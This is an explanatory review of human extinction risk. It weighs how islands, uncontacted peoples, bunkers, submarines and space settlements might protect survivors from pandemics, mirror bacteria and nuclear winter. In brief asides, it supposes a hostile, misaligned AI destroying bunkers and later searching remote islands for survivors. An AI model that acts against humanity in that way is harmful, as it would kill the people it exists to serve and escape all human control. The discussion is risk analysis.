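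All three leading countries have more than enough people for the species to survive. Iceland, the smallest, has nearly 400,000, about nine times the highest estimate of the number needed. Food is probably not the main problem either, since Boyd and Wilson (2022) found that all three could probably feed themselves even in a severe nuclear winter (*Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*).

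Boyd and Wilson worry more about trade. In a post about the 2022 study, they describe how New Zealand would struggle if ships stopped coming. It imports all its diesel and other refined fuel, and has closed its only refinery. Almost all its food travels by road, and it makes few of the spare parts its machines need. They think the country could end up with no industry and farming at an 18th-century level. That would be terrible for New Zealanders, but it would not be close to extinction, because people in the 18th century fed themselves with hand tools and animals, and their numbers grew.

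The rankings were designed mainly for disease, and the sea does little to protect an island if infected travellers land before it closes its borders. Boyd and Wilson say they had not explored how fast each country could close its borders. They also suggest that part of a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, might make a better refuge than the whole.

In *No Place to Hide?*, the most recent study, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) covered more hazards. They reviewed 152 documents on what helps a country get through years of reduced sunlight, a widespread loss of power and infrastructure, or a pandemic. They counted how often the literature named each country as resilient, and added countries that seemed to fit the same description. Australia did well against the widest range of hazards, but no country did well against all of them.

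The same feature of a refuge can help in one disaster and hurt in another. A remote island can keep infected people out, but it is far from anyone who could send replacement parts for a ruined power grid. A country with a large industrial base could make food without sunlight, but its factories probably rely on digital systems that a cyberattack or a solar storm could disable. Australia is an ally of the United States, so an enemy might attack it in a nuclear war.

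The review gives only modest support to the earlier rankings, because Boyd is one of its authors and, as Jehn and colleagues acknowledge, a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Other countries may be just as resilient but unstudied. Uruguay, for example, is far from likely nuclear targets, grows plenty of food and gets much of its electricity from dams.

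### Small islands and isolated peoples

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green (2018) look for islands thousands of kilometres from large settlements, with fertile land, fresh water, a harbour and high ground. They think the best population is between 100 and 1,000 people, because a larger group would be harder to govern and quarantine and a smaller one would have genetic problems.

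One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It has no airport, and a return trip by ship from Réunion takes 28 days. The main island covers about 7,000 square kilometres and has edible plants, thousands of sheep and mountains high enough to escape a tsunami. But its only residents are about 45 people who work at a research station and are not there to raise families. That is fewer than half the crew of 98 that always succeeded in Marin and Beluffi's starship simulation. The island also has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to build a ship and leave.

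Islands with families living on them are more promising. Pitcairn has about 50 people, and Easter Island has several thousand. A small island is still vulnerable to hurricanes, tsunamis and ships carrying infected people, and Turchin and Green warn that migrating birds could bring influenza. The great variety among islands helps, because a hurricane in the Caribbean doesn't affect Kerguelen, and cooling that covers an Arctic island in ice may leave a tropical one habitable.

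Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, cites an estimate by Survival International, a group that campaigns for indigenous peoples, that more than 100 peoples are largely uncontacted. They don't need stockpiled food because they hunt, gather or grow what they eat, and they already raise children where they live. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean probably number fewer than 100. They attack anyone who approaches, and they seem to have survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed.

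Beckstead thinks it would be very hard for a catastrophe to kill all these peoples at once. Many of them have no resistance to common diseases, so they are safe from an epidemic only as long as nobody brings it to them. They also have no large food reserves, which could be fatal if forests and fisheries failed for years. If they were the only survivors, they might never rebuild an industrial society, though they would have no obvious need for one.

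### Antarctic stations and bunkers

Roughly 1,000 people spend the winter at research stations in Antarctica. They are used to isolation; the American station at the South Pole, for example, normally has no flights for about eight months of the year. This makes the stations good places to sit out the early months of an epidemic. But they grow only some greenhouse vegetables and depend on imported fuel for heat. If no ship came, people at coastal stations might live for a time on fish, seals and penguins, while those inland would have to leave before their stores ran low. Few would have experience of living off the land, and almost none have children with them.

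Bunkers could hold far more people. Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, and Beckstead cites figures from around 2011 of 300,000 communal shelters with 4.5 months of food. That is long enough for most fallout to decay but much too short for a nuclear winter. When the food ran out, millions of people would come out and have to grow food in the same cold as everyone else.

At least nine governments, including those of the United States and Russia, have bunkers for keeping the government running after an attack. Much about the American ones is secret, so outsiders don't know how long their supplies would last. Officials might have too little warning to reach them, and an enemy would probably target any whose location it knew. The bunkers were also planned to preserve government rather than to repopulate, and Mount Weather in Virginia, one of the best known, was originally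 all-male.

Private companies have sold places in shelters. One American firm, Radius Engineering, said it had built 1,100 shelters by 2010 and that some could support people for up to five years. Another, Vivos, said it planned 6,000 places with a year's food, and a store of frozen sperm and eggs. Beckstead says government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food.

Almost nobody lives in a bunker before a disaster. This is a serious weakness against a disease that spreads before anyone notices it, because the owner may already be infected when he shuts the door. It matters little in a slow famine, when people have time to move in.

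### Submarines

A submarine crew is already sealed off from the surface when a disaster starts. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, estimate that the world has 130 to 150 nuclear-powered submarines and guess that 35 to 70 are at sea at any time. With about 100 people on each, that would be 3,500 to 7,000 in total. The numbers are very uncertain because navies keep them secret, and elsewhere in the paper Turchin and Green assume only about ten boats and 1,000 people.

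The reactor can run for many years and supplies power, fresh water and oxygen, so the crew's first problem is food. The longest known time that a submarine has stayed underwater is about three months. Turchin and Green consider converting an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. They allow 5 kilograms of food and other supplies per person per day. If the crew filled the missiles' share of the weight with supplies instead, these would last:

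(24 × 59,000 kg) / (155 × 5 kg per day) ≈ 1,827 days

That is five years, about as long as they think a submarine could go without a major overhaul in port. Most epidemics would burn out in that time. But Rodriguez allows for up to ten years of cold after a nuclear war, so the crew might have to come ashore halfway through.

The other problem is that most submariners are men. The US Navy opened its submarines to women in 2010 and had selected 50 for the Ohio class by 2016, but they were spread over several boats, each with two crews that take turns at sea. If five of a crew of 155 were women, the formula for effective population size gives at most about 19, and adding more men would not raise it above 20. With equal numbers of men and women, it would be 155. Frozen sperm and embryos would help with inbreeding, but there would still be few women to bear children.

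Crews of both men and women would be quite easy to arrange. Turchin and Green propose that navies make half of each crew female and stock the submarines with crop seeds, educational books and several tonnes of survival equipment. They think this could create 20 to 60 refuges at fairly little extra cost, whereas rebuilding one old submarine as a dedicated refuge might cost $100 million to $1 billion. They also suggest giving each refuge submarine a "port island" with stores and fertile land, where the crew could live afterwards. But they estimate only a 1 to 10 per cent chance that submarines would save humanity in a catastrophe where such refuges could help.

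### Settlements in space

A settlement on Mars would be out of reach of an epidemic or a nuclear winter on Earth, but only a self-sufficient one would be a refuge. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, distinguishes a permanent settlement that still trades with Earth from one that could survive the end of essential imports. For each supply that the settlement uses faster than it can replace, the time it has left is:

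(stock − minimum needed) / yearly shortfall

The settlement can last only as long as the essential supply that runs out first. If it had a twenty-year supply of food but only a two-year supply of a part its air system needed, it would last two years.

In one calculation by Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year needs about 1,800 tonnes of new equipment a year, or 1.8 tonnes per person. Local factories could supply some of it, but they would need machines, power and spare parts of their own. Nobody knows whether people could have healthy children in lower gravity and higher radiation. Turyshev thinks that habitats supported from Earth are a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years, but says that nobody can yet give a date for independence. Until settlements are independent, a catastrophe that ended launches from Earth would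 eventually kill the settlers too.

### The case for building a refuge

None of these places was designed to save the species, but the economist Robin Hanson, in a 2008 chapter that Beckstead quotes, argues for creating a refuge that is. Disasters vary in size, so there may be a fair chance that one leaves a population close to the minimum needed to continue. A small protected group could then determine whether humanity survives. Hanson thinks that even 100 people living permanently in a refuge would significantly improve humanity's chances.

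He suggests recruiting hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers for the refuge, along with the tools they already use, instead of engineers. A hundred people cannot run an industrial economy, and perhaps not even a farming one, so their machines would soon break down and most of their books would be useless.

Engineers add barriers and separate compartments to dangerous systems because they cannot foresee every way those systems might fail. The philosopher Karim Jebari proposes doing the same for humanity, with isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that always have people in them. A permanently occupied refuge would avoid the worst weakness of existing bunkers, which is that people have to reach them in time. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) adds that the best design would be independent of the surface, so that the people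 inside could survive whatever happened to the air and soil above them.

### When a refuge would decide the outcome

Beckstead replies that a refuge prevents extinction only if the people in it live through a catastrophe that everyone outside fails to survive, either at the time or afterwards. He goes through the disasters that people have proposed and finds very few that fit this description.

Some catastrophes are "overkill", meaning they are too destructive for refuges to help. One example is a hostile AI, which would probably have little trouble destroying a bunker. Others, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, are "underkill", because they would leave billions of people alive. Refuges also do little against damage that lasts a very long time, as severe climate change might, since the people inside must eventually come out.

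That leaves intense but brief disasters, and Beckstead finds only two in which a refuge might plausibly hold the sole survivors. One is a disease engineered to kill everyone, though it would still have to reach uncontacted peoples. The other is a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout over the whole planet. Nobody is publicly known to have built one, and the fallout would probably spread too unevenly to kill everyone. It might also last for decades, far longer than the food in any existing shelter.

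After an asteroid strike, a huge eruption or a nuclear war, the danger would be famine. A refuge would hold a tiny share of the world's remaining food, so its stores would matter only if people elsewhere could not keep enough for themselves. Those people might share their food so evenly that everyone starved, as Denkenberger fears, or destroy it in fighting. A secret, well-stocked refuge might then be the only place where people still had enough to eat. But an armed group that seized and held a grain store would survive in the same way.

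Beckstead sees a somewhat better case for refuges after a social collapse. He expects more than 1 person in 10,000 to survive such a collapse, which would be over 830,000 people today, so a refuge would barely increase the number of survivors. But it could be the only place with food, tools, skills and people ready to work together. This might speed up recovery, but it would prevent extinction only if the scattered survivors would otherwise have died out.

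Turchin and Green think he is too pessimistic, because larger disasters are usually rarer. Asteroids 10 kilometres across strike about a thirtieth as often as those 1 kilometre across, and asteroids 100 kilometres across are about thirty times rarer again. If submarines could save humanity only from the middle size, they would be useful in about 3 per cent of these impacts, and only 0.1 per cent would be too large for them. Submarines would therefore help in about 30 out of 31 impacts that could kill everyone outside them.

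The calculation is a good answer to the view that most extinction-level disasters would destroy refuges too. It does not answer Beckstead's main objection, because it assumes that a 10-kilometre asteroid would leave no survivors outside the submarines. If some fishers and farmers would survive the impact anyway, the submarines would not be needed to prevent extinction. Turchin and Green also expect engineered diseases to become much more dangerous than Beckstead does, a disagreement about the hazard more than about refuges.

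Estimates of a refuge's value can also be too high if they use its chance of surviving an ordinary global catastrophe. A refuge prevents extinction only if it survives a catastrophe that kills everyone outside it, and the better people are at surviving outside, the worse that catastrophe has to be. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone outside a refuge. The refuge might survive 90 per cent of global catastrophes but only 10 per cent of those that kill every herder, islander and submarine crew. It would then cut the chance of extinction only to 9 in 10,000, whereas using the 90 per cent figure would give 1 in 10,000.

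This makes improving places where people already live, by putting seeds on submarines or spare parts on islands, more attractive than digging a new shelter. Beckstead would rather spend the money on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or on ways to produce food quickly after a disaster. His argument is weakest for dangers that nobody has thought of, as Jebari would say, although Beckstead expects most of those to be too large or too small for a shelter to matter as well.

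The table below gives a rough judgement of how well each kind of refuge would protect people. It leaves out misaligned AI because people could not rely on any of these places against one. Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might not bother to search remote islands at first but could decide to later.

| Refuge | Disease | Nuclear attack and fallout | Years of darkness | Extreme heat | Long loss of trade |
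|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large island states | Good if borders close in time | Good, but allies of nuclear powers may be targets | Good for a few, mostly in the south | Better in cool or high places | People survive, but industry may not |
| Small inhabited islands | Good until a ship or infected bird arrives | Good if remote | Uncertain, as fishing may fail | Poor in the tropics | Good if they grow their own food |
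| Uncontacted peoples | Good unless someone brings it in | Good | Uncertain, with no large food stores | Poor in the tropics | Almost no effect |
| Antarctic stations | Good in winter | Good | Until food and fuel run out | Good while supplies last | Poor |
| Bunkers | Good only if people enter uninfected | Good unless attacked directly | Usually a year at most | Brief, and only with cooling | Poor |
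| Submarines | Good if the crew boards uninfected | Good at sea | About three months now, five years if converted | Brief, in deep water | Poor without a port |
| Settlements in space | Good | Good | Until supplies from Earth run out | Until supplies from Earth run out | Poor |

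## Whether disease could reach and kill everyone

A refuge protects people from an epidemic only if nobody inside already has the disease and nobody brings it in later. To end humanity, a disease would have to get into nearly every refuge and kill nearly everyone there.

### Reach and lethality

A disease's reach is the share of people who catch it, and its lethality is the share of those who die. To cause extinction, both would have to be almost total. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave 830,000 people alive, as would one that infected 99.99 per cent of people and killed all of them.

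According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), a disease would have to spread to remote populations, overcome the genetic resistance that a few people have, and get past detection, drugs and other countermeasures to kill everyone. Evolution may also lower the risk. A germ that kills its host quickly has less time to infect anyone else, so natural selection tends not to produce the deadliest possible strains. This trade-off between deadliness and spread is weaker when people pass a disease on before they fall ill.

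Some known diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others have infected more than 95 per cent of a population, but no known disease has done both. Infecting 95 per cent of humanity would still fall well short of what extinction requires, because 415 million people would remain uninfected.

ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a disease could also end the species by making nearly everyone infertile. He thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that describes how that could happen. He finds it more plausible that disease would contribute alongside other causes.

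### How many people an epidemic misses

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R0. This is the number of people whom an average case infects when nobody is immune yet. An epidemic usually ends before everyone has caught the disease, because infectious people increasingly meet others who have already had it. If s is the share of people who never catch it, the standard final-size equation is:

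s = exp(−R0(1 − s))

If a share s of the population escapes infection over the whole epidemic, a share 1 − s catches the disease. Each infected person exposes R0 others on average, which makes R0(1 − s) exposures per person in the population. If the exposures fall at random, the chance of receiving none, and so escaping, is exp(−R0(1 − s)). This gives the equation s = exp(−R0(1 − s)), which can be solved by trying values of s until the two sides agree. When R0 is 3, s is about 0.06, since exp(−3 × 0.94) is about 0.06.

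| People each case infects at first (R0) | Share never infected | People never infected, out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 per cent | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 6 per cent | 490 million |
| 5 | 0.7 per cent | 58 million |
| 10 | 0.005 per cent | 380,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003 per cent | 2,500 |
| 20 | 0.0000002 per cent | 17 |

Estimates of the basic reproduction number for measles, one of the most contagious diseases, usually run from 12 to 18. The equation leaves about 50,000 people uninfected worldwide at 12 and about 130 at 18, so on its own it is not very reassuring.

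The equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but some people have far fewer contacts than others. When R0 is 10, an average person receives about ten exposures, while someone with a tenth of the usual contacts receives about one and has a 37 per cent chance of escaping infection. If 1 per cent of humanity had that few contacts, about 30 million of them would never catch the disease, compared with 380,000 people worldwide if everyone mixed evenly. People on an island that no ship visits would not be exposed at all, however contagious the disease is.

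People also change their behaviour when they see others dying. They stay at home, close roads and turn strangers away, so the average number of people each case infects falls below R0. A deadlier disease gives them a stronger reason to do this.

The equation is too optimistic because it assumes that people meet fewer others as the population shrinks. Survivors might instead crowd together, so that each still met as many living people as before. If the disease also killed everyone who caught it, no immune people would build up to slow the epidemic, and in this version of the model it would continue until everyone who kept mixing was dead. Survival would depend on groups that stayed apart until the disease was gone. A disease that lives only in people disappears when it runs out of people to infect, but one that also lives in animals can return years later.

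### What past epidemics did

The 1918 influenza spread to virtually every human community, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. But ÓhÉigeartaigh gives estimates of 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, or at most about 5 per cent of humanity.

The few places that kept out or delayed the 1918 influenza pandemic matter when judging whether a disease could kill everyone. American Samoa quarantined arriving ships and recorded no deaths from the pandemic. In neighbouring Western Samoa, the authorities let passengers land from an infected ship, and about a fifth of the population died. Australia's quarantine kept the disease out until early 1919, and the country's death rate was lower than New Zealand's. Both successful quarantines depended on the authorities already knowing that influenza was killing people elsewhere.

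The epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas in 1492 were much deadlier. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that they killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report losses in the north-east of North America of 86 per cent among the Massachusett, 95 per cent among the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98 per cent among the Western Abenaki. Several diseases often arrived at once in populations with no immunity to any of them.

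These losses show that recovering from one disease does not protect people from the next. Infection alone would probably have killed fewer people, because war, hunger and forced labour also killed many in the same period. Even these populations did not die out. Abenaki communities still exist in Quebec and New England. If 98 per cent of people died today, 166 million would be left.

Researchers have identified disease as a contributing factor in 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Most of these cases are amphibians, and one is a species of rat that lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Humanity's situation is not much like either. The rat had a single small range, so it had no distant populations that might have escaped the disease. The fungus behind many amphibian losses infects hundreds of species, so it can persist in common frogs while it kills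 the last of a rare one. But a disease with only one host species usually fades out as that host becomes scarce.

### What engineering could change

The trade-off between killing and spreading limits what evolution tends to produce, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that biotechnology might let someone combine traits that natural selection keeps apart. They note that researchers with no harmful intent have already made some viruses more transmissible, more lethal or harder to treat. They found no evidence that any state weapons programme had tried to create a disease capable of ending humanity, and judged that terrorist groups had so far lacked the ability to cause a global catastrophe. They worry that the technology will become cheaper and that more people will know how to use it.

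An engineered disease might overcome drugs and immunity, but it would still have to reach isolated groups. It would also keep evolving after release, and milder strains might spread further than the original.

Whether people have warning could matter most. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two published scenarios that end in the collapse of civilisation, not in extinction. In one, a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and policing. In the other, a disease infects most of humanity before anyone notices symptoms, so nobody would know to impose a quarantine like American Samoa's in time. But groups cut off before the outbreak would still be safe.

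### Three ways to estimate the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to know whether preventing extinction by disease was worth the money, so they used three methods to estimate roughly how likely such an extinction was.

In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, the median estimate was a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural one would.

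They also started from an earlier estimate of laboratory accidents. It put the yearly chance that American research on potential pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research was American. Finally, they assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse:

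0.002 to 0.1 per cent × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 = 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million a year

Their third method extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Deadlier attacks are rarer, and their frequency follows a power law. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, the chance that an attack kills more than N people is roughly N^(−0.5), which is 14 in a million when N is 5 billion. They assumed one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that an attack on that scale would lead to extinction. For wars, they used an exponent of −0.41, one new war every two years, and a 10 per cent chance that biological weapons caused the deaths.

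| Method | Estimated risk | Assumed chance of the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 20,000 in a million by 2100 | None; participants judged the whole risk |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 1.6 to 80 in a million per century | 1 in 10,000, given a pandemic |
| Terrorism | 140 in a million per century | 1 in 10, given over 5 billion deaths |
| Biological warfare | 50 in a million per century | 1 in 10, given over 5 billion deaths |

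The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest, and Toby Ord's estimate is higher still. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their results initial guesses and say the true risk could differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because the calculations from past data leave out future technology.

None of the methods examines whether the last survivors would die. The calculations from accidents, attacks and wars assume an answer, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction as somewhat arbitrary. The 1 in 10 chance of extinction after five billion deaths looks high, because 3.3 billion people would remain, and Rodriguez considers extinction very unlikely even with 800 million left after a nuclear war. If that chance were also 1 in 10,000, the terrorism estimate would fall from 140 in a million per century to 0.14 in a million.

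The power law is also a weak guide at this scale. Most recorded attacks killed few people or none, so using it to estimate the chance of 5 billion deaths means extrapolating far beyond the data. The same formula gives a 1 in 280,000 chance that an attack kills 80 billion people, nearly ten times the world's population, so the pattern must break down at some death toll, though nobody knows which.

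### Mirror bacteria

Every disease discussed so far needs people, or a limited range of animals, to persist. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which might persist without these hosts. Many molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and existing life could not evolve into one, because it would have to reverse all its complex molecules at once.

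Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might respond weakly to mirror bacteria, because they recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and those shapes would be reversed. Bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the body normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. Animals and plants seem to share this weakness, so one type of mirror bacterium might infect a very wide range of species. The viruses and many of the microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

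Isolation would then give much less protection. Islanders could turn away ships, but they could not keep out every bird or keep the bacteria out of their soil forever. If the bacteria lived in soil and water, they would survive without human hosts, so a submarine crew that waited five years would come ashore to the same danger. The bacteria might also kill crops and livestock, so people who escaped infection could starve.

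Such an organism could end a population without ever causing an outbreak that killed nearly everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone had a 5 per cent chance of a fatal infection each year. Even if nothing else killed them, only 21 per cent of newborns would live to 30. If women had their children at about that age, each woman who reached it would need to have more than nine children to keep the population steady. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, 74 per cent of newborns would live to 30, and fewer than three children each would be enough.

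Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not claim that the bacteria would cause human extinction. They think drugs and resistant crops could not protect the world's ecosystems but might give limited or local protection. Local protection could decide whether humanity survived, since a few thousand people might be enough. Those people would have to keep making the drugs and protecting their food indefinitely. An industrial country might manage this better than a remote island or an uncontacted people, even though isolation usually helps in an epidemic.

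### What scientists dispute

Most of the 38 scientists were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves. They changed their minds after a review that fills a 299-page technical report, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. But no mirror organism exists to test, so they had to reason from experiments on mirror molecules and from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria.

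It is uncertain whether a mirror bacterium could compete outside a laboratory, because many nutrients in nature are left- or right-handed and it could use fewer of them. Adamala and colleagues accept this disadvantage but think that freedom from predators could outweigh it. It is also uncertain whether a mirror bacterium could infect people effectively. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article from kz24.news, British science advisers have noted that reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells.

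Experts have not settled how large the risk is. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of an American workshop, records a suggestion that natural barriers may limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism, and a call for research to narrow the gap between experts' assessments of the risk. These are the views of individual speakers, not of the National Academies.

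Some researchers object to the timing of the warning more than to its content. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some were not convinced it was wise to call for moratoriums so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible. Adamala and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the ability to create it was at least a decade away. They see that time as a chance to act early, because nobody could remove the organism once it had spread.

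### Research and policy in 2026

Adamala and colleagues recommend a ban on work intended to create mirror bacteria, but not on research into individual mirror molecules, which could lead to long-lasting medicines. Researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks, according to an article in Think Global Health.

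In July 2026, the United States went further and prohibited federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in certain ways, including the creation of mirror organisms (United States Government, 2026). The policy does not make privately funded work illegal, and it only encourages institutions that receive no federal money to follow equivalent rules. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation.

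As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on a new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. Scientists disagreed about whether a ban was appropriate yet. They also criticised the policy's wider rules on disease research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy's vague wording could make it too lax or too strict in practice.

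A ban in one country would not stop someone elsewhere from creating the organism. In the same month as the US policy, RAND, an American research organisation, published a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life "by anyone, anywhere" (*Mirror Life*, 2026). The first step is cooperation with other scientific powers, especially China, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. RAND's researchers doubt that governments could wait for warning signs, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded.

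Work on detecting mirror life has barely begun. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that researchers at two British universities have proposed adding fluorescent probes to a sample and measuring the twist of the light they emit, which could reveal reversed molecules. The researchers have not tested the method yet, but plan to try some of the probes on ordinary cells.

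## Nuclear winter, eruptions and asteroid impacts

A large nuclear war, a very large eruption or an asteroid impact could each block sunlight over the whole planet and ruin harvests for years. Isolation can protect a group from an epidemic, but not from a global loss of sunlight. Shared dangers of this kind weaken Rodriguez's argument.

### How particles cause a famine

All three disasters throw fine particles high into the air. Burning cities produce soot, volcanoes release sulphur gas that turns into tiny droplets, and an asteroid impact raises dust and sulphur and may start fires. The harm depends largely on how high the particles go. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove them fairly quickly, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). In the stratosphere, a calm layer that begins 9 to 17 kilometres up, they can stay for years.

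Soot can also rise on its own, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) found that the soot would then spread around the world. As less sunlight reaches the ground, the land cools quickly and the ocean more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls, and crops may not ripen before the next frost.

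The particles eventually settle out. If the same fraction leaves the air each year, the amount left after t years is:

M(t) = M(0) × e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the time the soot takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting amount. For a war between India and Pakistan, Mills and colleagues calculate a τ of 8.7 years, which would leave 32 per cent of the soot in the stratosphere after ten years. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, reports 4.2 years from another model, which would leave 9 per cent.

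### From soot to deaths

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates by Xia and colleagues (2022) that over 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Xia and colleagues modelled how the cooling from six possible wars would affect crops and fisheries. They assumed that countries stopped trading food, that people ate half of the grain now fed to animals, and that all stored food ran out in the first year. They also assumed that each country gave 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it could, and no food to everyone else.

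| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest of these wars, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and crops yield 7 per cent fewer calories. In the largest, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C and crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories three to four years after the war.

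These figures are for the world of 2010, which had 6.7 billion people, so even the largest war would leave 1 to 1.4 billion with enough to eat. That is over a hundred thousand times the few thousand who might be enough to continue the species.

The model could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out killing frosts, lost pollinators and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would all make the famine worse. It also leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little light, which would ease it. For the famine to cause extinction, the model would have to be so wrong that the last billion people died as well as the first five billion.

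### Whether the soot would rise

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. They work at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons. They used the same climate model as Mills and colleagues and simulated the same kind of war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

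Mills and colleagues assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres. Reisner and colleagues instead simulated the fires, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes. Most of this soot stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it, and no nuclear winter followed. When they put 5 million tonnes at roughly the height Mills and colleagues had assumed, they got similar cooling. The two groups therefore disagree much more about how cities burn than about how the climate responds.

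Hess reports that Alan Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated fire was far too weak. Reisner and colleagues had modelled a suburb of Atlanta, with 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre in the area that Robock's group expected to burn. A firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single rising column, needs about 4 grams per square centimetre. The simulation covered only 40 minutes, whereas the firestorms of the Second World War lasted for hours. The simulation also assumed dry air, so it left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, which can push smoke higher.

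Reisner and colleagues then simulated much heavier fuel loads. Even with about 72 grams per square centimetre, only about 6 per cent of the soot reached the stratosphere. They also argue that concrete buildings would collapse into rubble, which would deprive the fires of oxygen.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) found that either side could be right, depending on how much fuel burns. With 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot soon left the air and did not affect the global climate. With 16 grams and a hundred simultaneous firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Even then, the effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies.

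The National Academies reviewed the field in 2025, without running any models, and found large uncertainties at every step. Their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the largest war above, because they think countries would probably use only about half of their arsenals. When they launched the study, they asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That makes sense for most planning, but extreme cases matter most for extinction, because milder wars would leave billions of people alive.

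The dispute about soot is less important to whether anyone survives than it seems, because even in the severe models about a billion people still have food. If Reisner and colleagues are right, nuclear war is even less likely to cause extinction.

### Recent work on soot and crops

In 2026, researchers at the University of Exeter modelled a war on the border between Russia and Ukraine that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In the first year, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average, with falls of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The disruption lasted about six years, according to *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026). But the Russian news site Rambler points out that the researchers took the amount of soot from calculations for South Asia and did not estimate how much there is to burn in Eastern Europe,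 so the study cannot show whether a war there would send that much soot into the stratosphere.

In 2025, Shi and colleagues simulated maize harvests in 38,572 places after wars that released between 5 and 165 million tonnes of soot, PreventionWeb reports. Even if farmers adapted, yields would take 7 to 12 years to recover, according to ScienceBlog. Planting varieties that tolerate cold and ripen quickly would raise production by 10 per cent compared with doing nothing. That gain is small relative to the world's need for food, but a farming village would only have to feed itself.

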